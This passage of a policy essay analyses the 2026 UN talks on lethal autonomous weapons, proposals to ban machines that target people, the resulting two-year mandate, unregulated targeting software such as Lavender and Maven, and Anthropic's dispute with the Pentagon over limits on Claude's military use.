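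The draft required that, after an attack, states hold individuals accountable and have effective ways to investigate and report possible violations. The chair said measures on responsibility and accountability remain, though France wanted more work on how they would operate in practice.

Several of the deletions bear directly on process objections. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, explainability, traceability, predictability or reliability. It also covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas the earlier text covered all international law. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Explainability and traceability would have helped an investigator find out why a munition struck a particular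 man. Anyone who thinks a lawful killing can still be wrong could most obviously have relied on the reference to ethics.

In a 1 September statement, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates describing the agreed text instead spoke of "control and human judgment", which a state could read as allowing a weapon's own safety mechanisms to supply part of the control.

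Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. This narrow reading fits poorly with the structure of the chair's December draft. Reaching Critical Will reports that he had moved the human-control phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons.

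### A ban on machines that target people

The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, want a much simpler rule for attacks on people. ICRC (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and to let the rest target only objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Both would regulate the remaining weapons. Human Rights Watch also supports the ban on targeting people, but told states in September that the ban could wait for treaty negotiations, so as not to hold up the text.

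A ban would meet most of the process objections in the man's case. No munition could dive on him for matching a profile, so nobody would have to ask whether the profile treated men unfairly or whether a sensor could recognise surrender. A person would have to choose him, and could change her mind if he knelt to wash. The ban would also give legal force to the convention on which Sparrow bases his argument about respect.

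The ban would do much less for soldiers inside military objects. An autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank without anyone considering its crew. If a barracks counts as military by nature, the weapon could also bomb it with conscripts asleep inside. A soldier would have a right to a human decision only while he was outside his tank, which would be strange if the ban rested on a right of every soldier to individual consideration.

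The distinction makes more sense as a rule about evidence. A tank's shape and heat are good evidence that it is a lawful target, but no measurement reliably shows that a person is a fighter. This reason would no longer hold if sensors became good enough. Supporters who would keep the ban even then have to argue that selecting a person by machine is degrading in a way that selecting a tank is not. Many people seem to feel this, and states can make law on that basis, as they have for the treatment of corpses.

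The ban has a military drawback, because infantry do much of the fighting in most wars. An army short of soldiers could not send unsupervised munitions against an infantry assault across open ground, even if no civilian had been there for months. It could still use drones whose pilots chose each target, unless jamming cut the links before the pilots could choose. Some lawful attacks would then fail, leaving the defending soldiers in greater danger.

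The UN human rights office gives a reason for the ban that has little to do with process. It warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A ban would not bind criminal gangs, but it might reduce how many of these weapons manufacturers build and governments buy.

### Permission under conditions

The alternative is to let armies use autonomous weapons against people but limit where, for how long, against what and under whose supervision. The December draft listed such limits for autonomous weapons in general. It also proposed restricting them to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter, which would have nearly ruled out people as targets. States did not keep that restriction in a form that satisfied the Red Cross, which was still asking for one in August.

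Conditions help most when they let a commander know more about the people her weapon will encounter. Using the invented figures for villagers returning to the road, shortening the search from two hours to five minutes cuts the risk from about 4 per cent to under 0.2 per cent. If she has also just watched the whole strip through a drone's camera and seen only enemy soldiers, she can come close to verifying everyone in it before launch.

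Other limits reduce the number of deaths without improving anyone's treatment. Suppose 20 people remain in a cleared strip, 15 of them fighters, and a munition strikes whomever it detects first. If it may attack only once, it has a one in four chance of killing a civilian. Twenty such munitions, each hitting a different person, would kill all five civilians. Limiting the attack to one strike therefore prevents most of the harm, but the person struck is still as likely to be a civilian as anyone else there, and the commander has no better reason for killing him.

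Supervision meets Lieblich's objection about discretion if the supervisor can see each target and has time to stop the attack. It doesn't satisfy someone who thinks a person must actively choose whom to kill, because the munition will attack if the supervisor does nothing. None of these conditions would answer Sparrow's objection, because a munition limited to five minutes above a trench still selects the soldier it kills by measuring him.

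Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an army obeyed either kind of rule. Limits on time and area usually appear in orders that the enemy never sees. A ban would at least make some weapons unlawful to possess, and inspectors could look for target profiles that represent people. But a software update can make a drone that targets trucks target people instead, so an inspection would show only what the drone could do at the time.

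### Two more years without a decision on binding rules

States had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called on the Review Conference to give states one year to negotiate a protocol.

Support had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the parties (70 of 128). In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke for a treaty at the conference. These figures measure different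 things, since a state can vote for a resolution in New York without pressing for an immediate treaty in Geneva.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria had argued in September that armies were adopting the technology too fast for more delay, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. It also said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the questions the experts had left open.

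The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia had told the preparatory committee that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. It wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines. In September, the American delegate had called for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel argued earlier in the talks that existing law is adequate and that autonomous weapons might obey it better than soldiers do.

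These three states are right that the law applies to autonomous weapons, but existing law doesn't settle how much of the targeting process people must carry out. The Red Cross and Sari read the same duty to verify in nearly opposite ways, and governments could disagree in the same way. An army that took the permissive reading could leave verification to a munition, which another army would consider unlawful. National guidelines would leave this disagreement in place, which suits a government that wants to decide for itself.

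The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russian procedural objections had forced it to cancel several meetings that week. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, "alongside other possible measures", as Anews puts it. The group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

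Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to another Anews report. The mandate is consistent with both views because it neither guarantees a treaty nor rules one out. But its focus on applying existing law will make verification easier to discuss than dignity.

The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a treaty in 2028 as well. As an alternative, Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. But a treaty made there might not include the states whose weapons it was meant to limit, as happened with the Ottawa Convention on mines. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject elsewhere.

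### Software outside the rules

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the machine-driven targeting reported from recent wars. Lavender, the Gospel and Maven produce names, places or rankings for people to act on. If an officer has to approve each strike, these systems fall outside the December draft's description of an autonomous weapon, however little the officer knows about the target. The chair's emphasis on capability might extend the description to a system that could fire without the officer if someone switched off the approval step, depending on its connection to a weapon.

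This boundary fits awkwardly with the draft's own safeguards, which call for states to reduce automation bias and provide interfaces that operators can understand. Those measures would help someone supervising a munition, but they matter at least as much for an officer who has a minute to review each name on a list, and the draft does not cover that officer. A strict treaty could also give an army a reason to add an approval button to a system that would otherwise be unlawful. Adding the button would be an improvement only if the person pressing it had the information, time, expertise and authority to refuse.

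There are sensible reasons for leaving this software to other rules. People apply the force, so all existing law, including the duty to verify, already governs their decisions. The category is also very broad. A map that shows hospitals and a program that ranks suspected fighters may both help an officer decide, but a treaty strict enough for the program would be far too strict for the map. A state that disliked limits on autonomous weapons could use an argument about maps to delay the rest of the treaty.

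One proposal, the CSIS paper's wider definition of a weapon system, would cover some targeting software but might still exclude a program that only ranks people for an officer. Some lawyers would instead apply Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the British organisation takes its name. The article requires states to review the legality of any new "means or method of warfare", and choosing targets from a ranked list is arguably a method. A review could examine the whole arrangement, including the threshold and the time each officer has. But states conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them.

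In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it promise to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't binding and sets no standard for what an approver must know.

Armies could put more exact requirements in their contracts, and sellers can set terms too. Procurement is the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together, according to a description of research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also in UNODA's programme. A contract could, for example, require a program to log what it discarded or to show an officer the best evidence that a man is a civilian.

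### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company limiting military operations. It also said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

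Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mainly justified the restriction on weapons by saying that current models were not reliable enough. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection was about outcomes, so it would no longer apply once models became reliable enough. The restriction also did not cover software that proposes targets, so an officer could still use Claude to rank them. Anthropic therefore drew much the same line as the one drawn in Geneva.

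A supplier can act without waiting for 128 states to agree, and its refusal matters most when the army has no equally good alternative. But nobody elected the company, and the Pentagon reasonably argued that rules for war should not depend on a firm's terms of service. An army can also escape those terms by switching to a competitor that asks for less. If Anthropic had gone further and required officers to examine independent evidence before approving a target, it would have had little chance of knowing whether they did so on a classified network.
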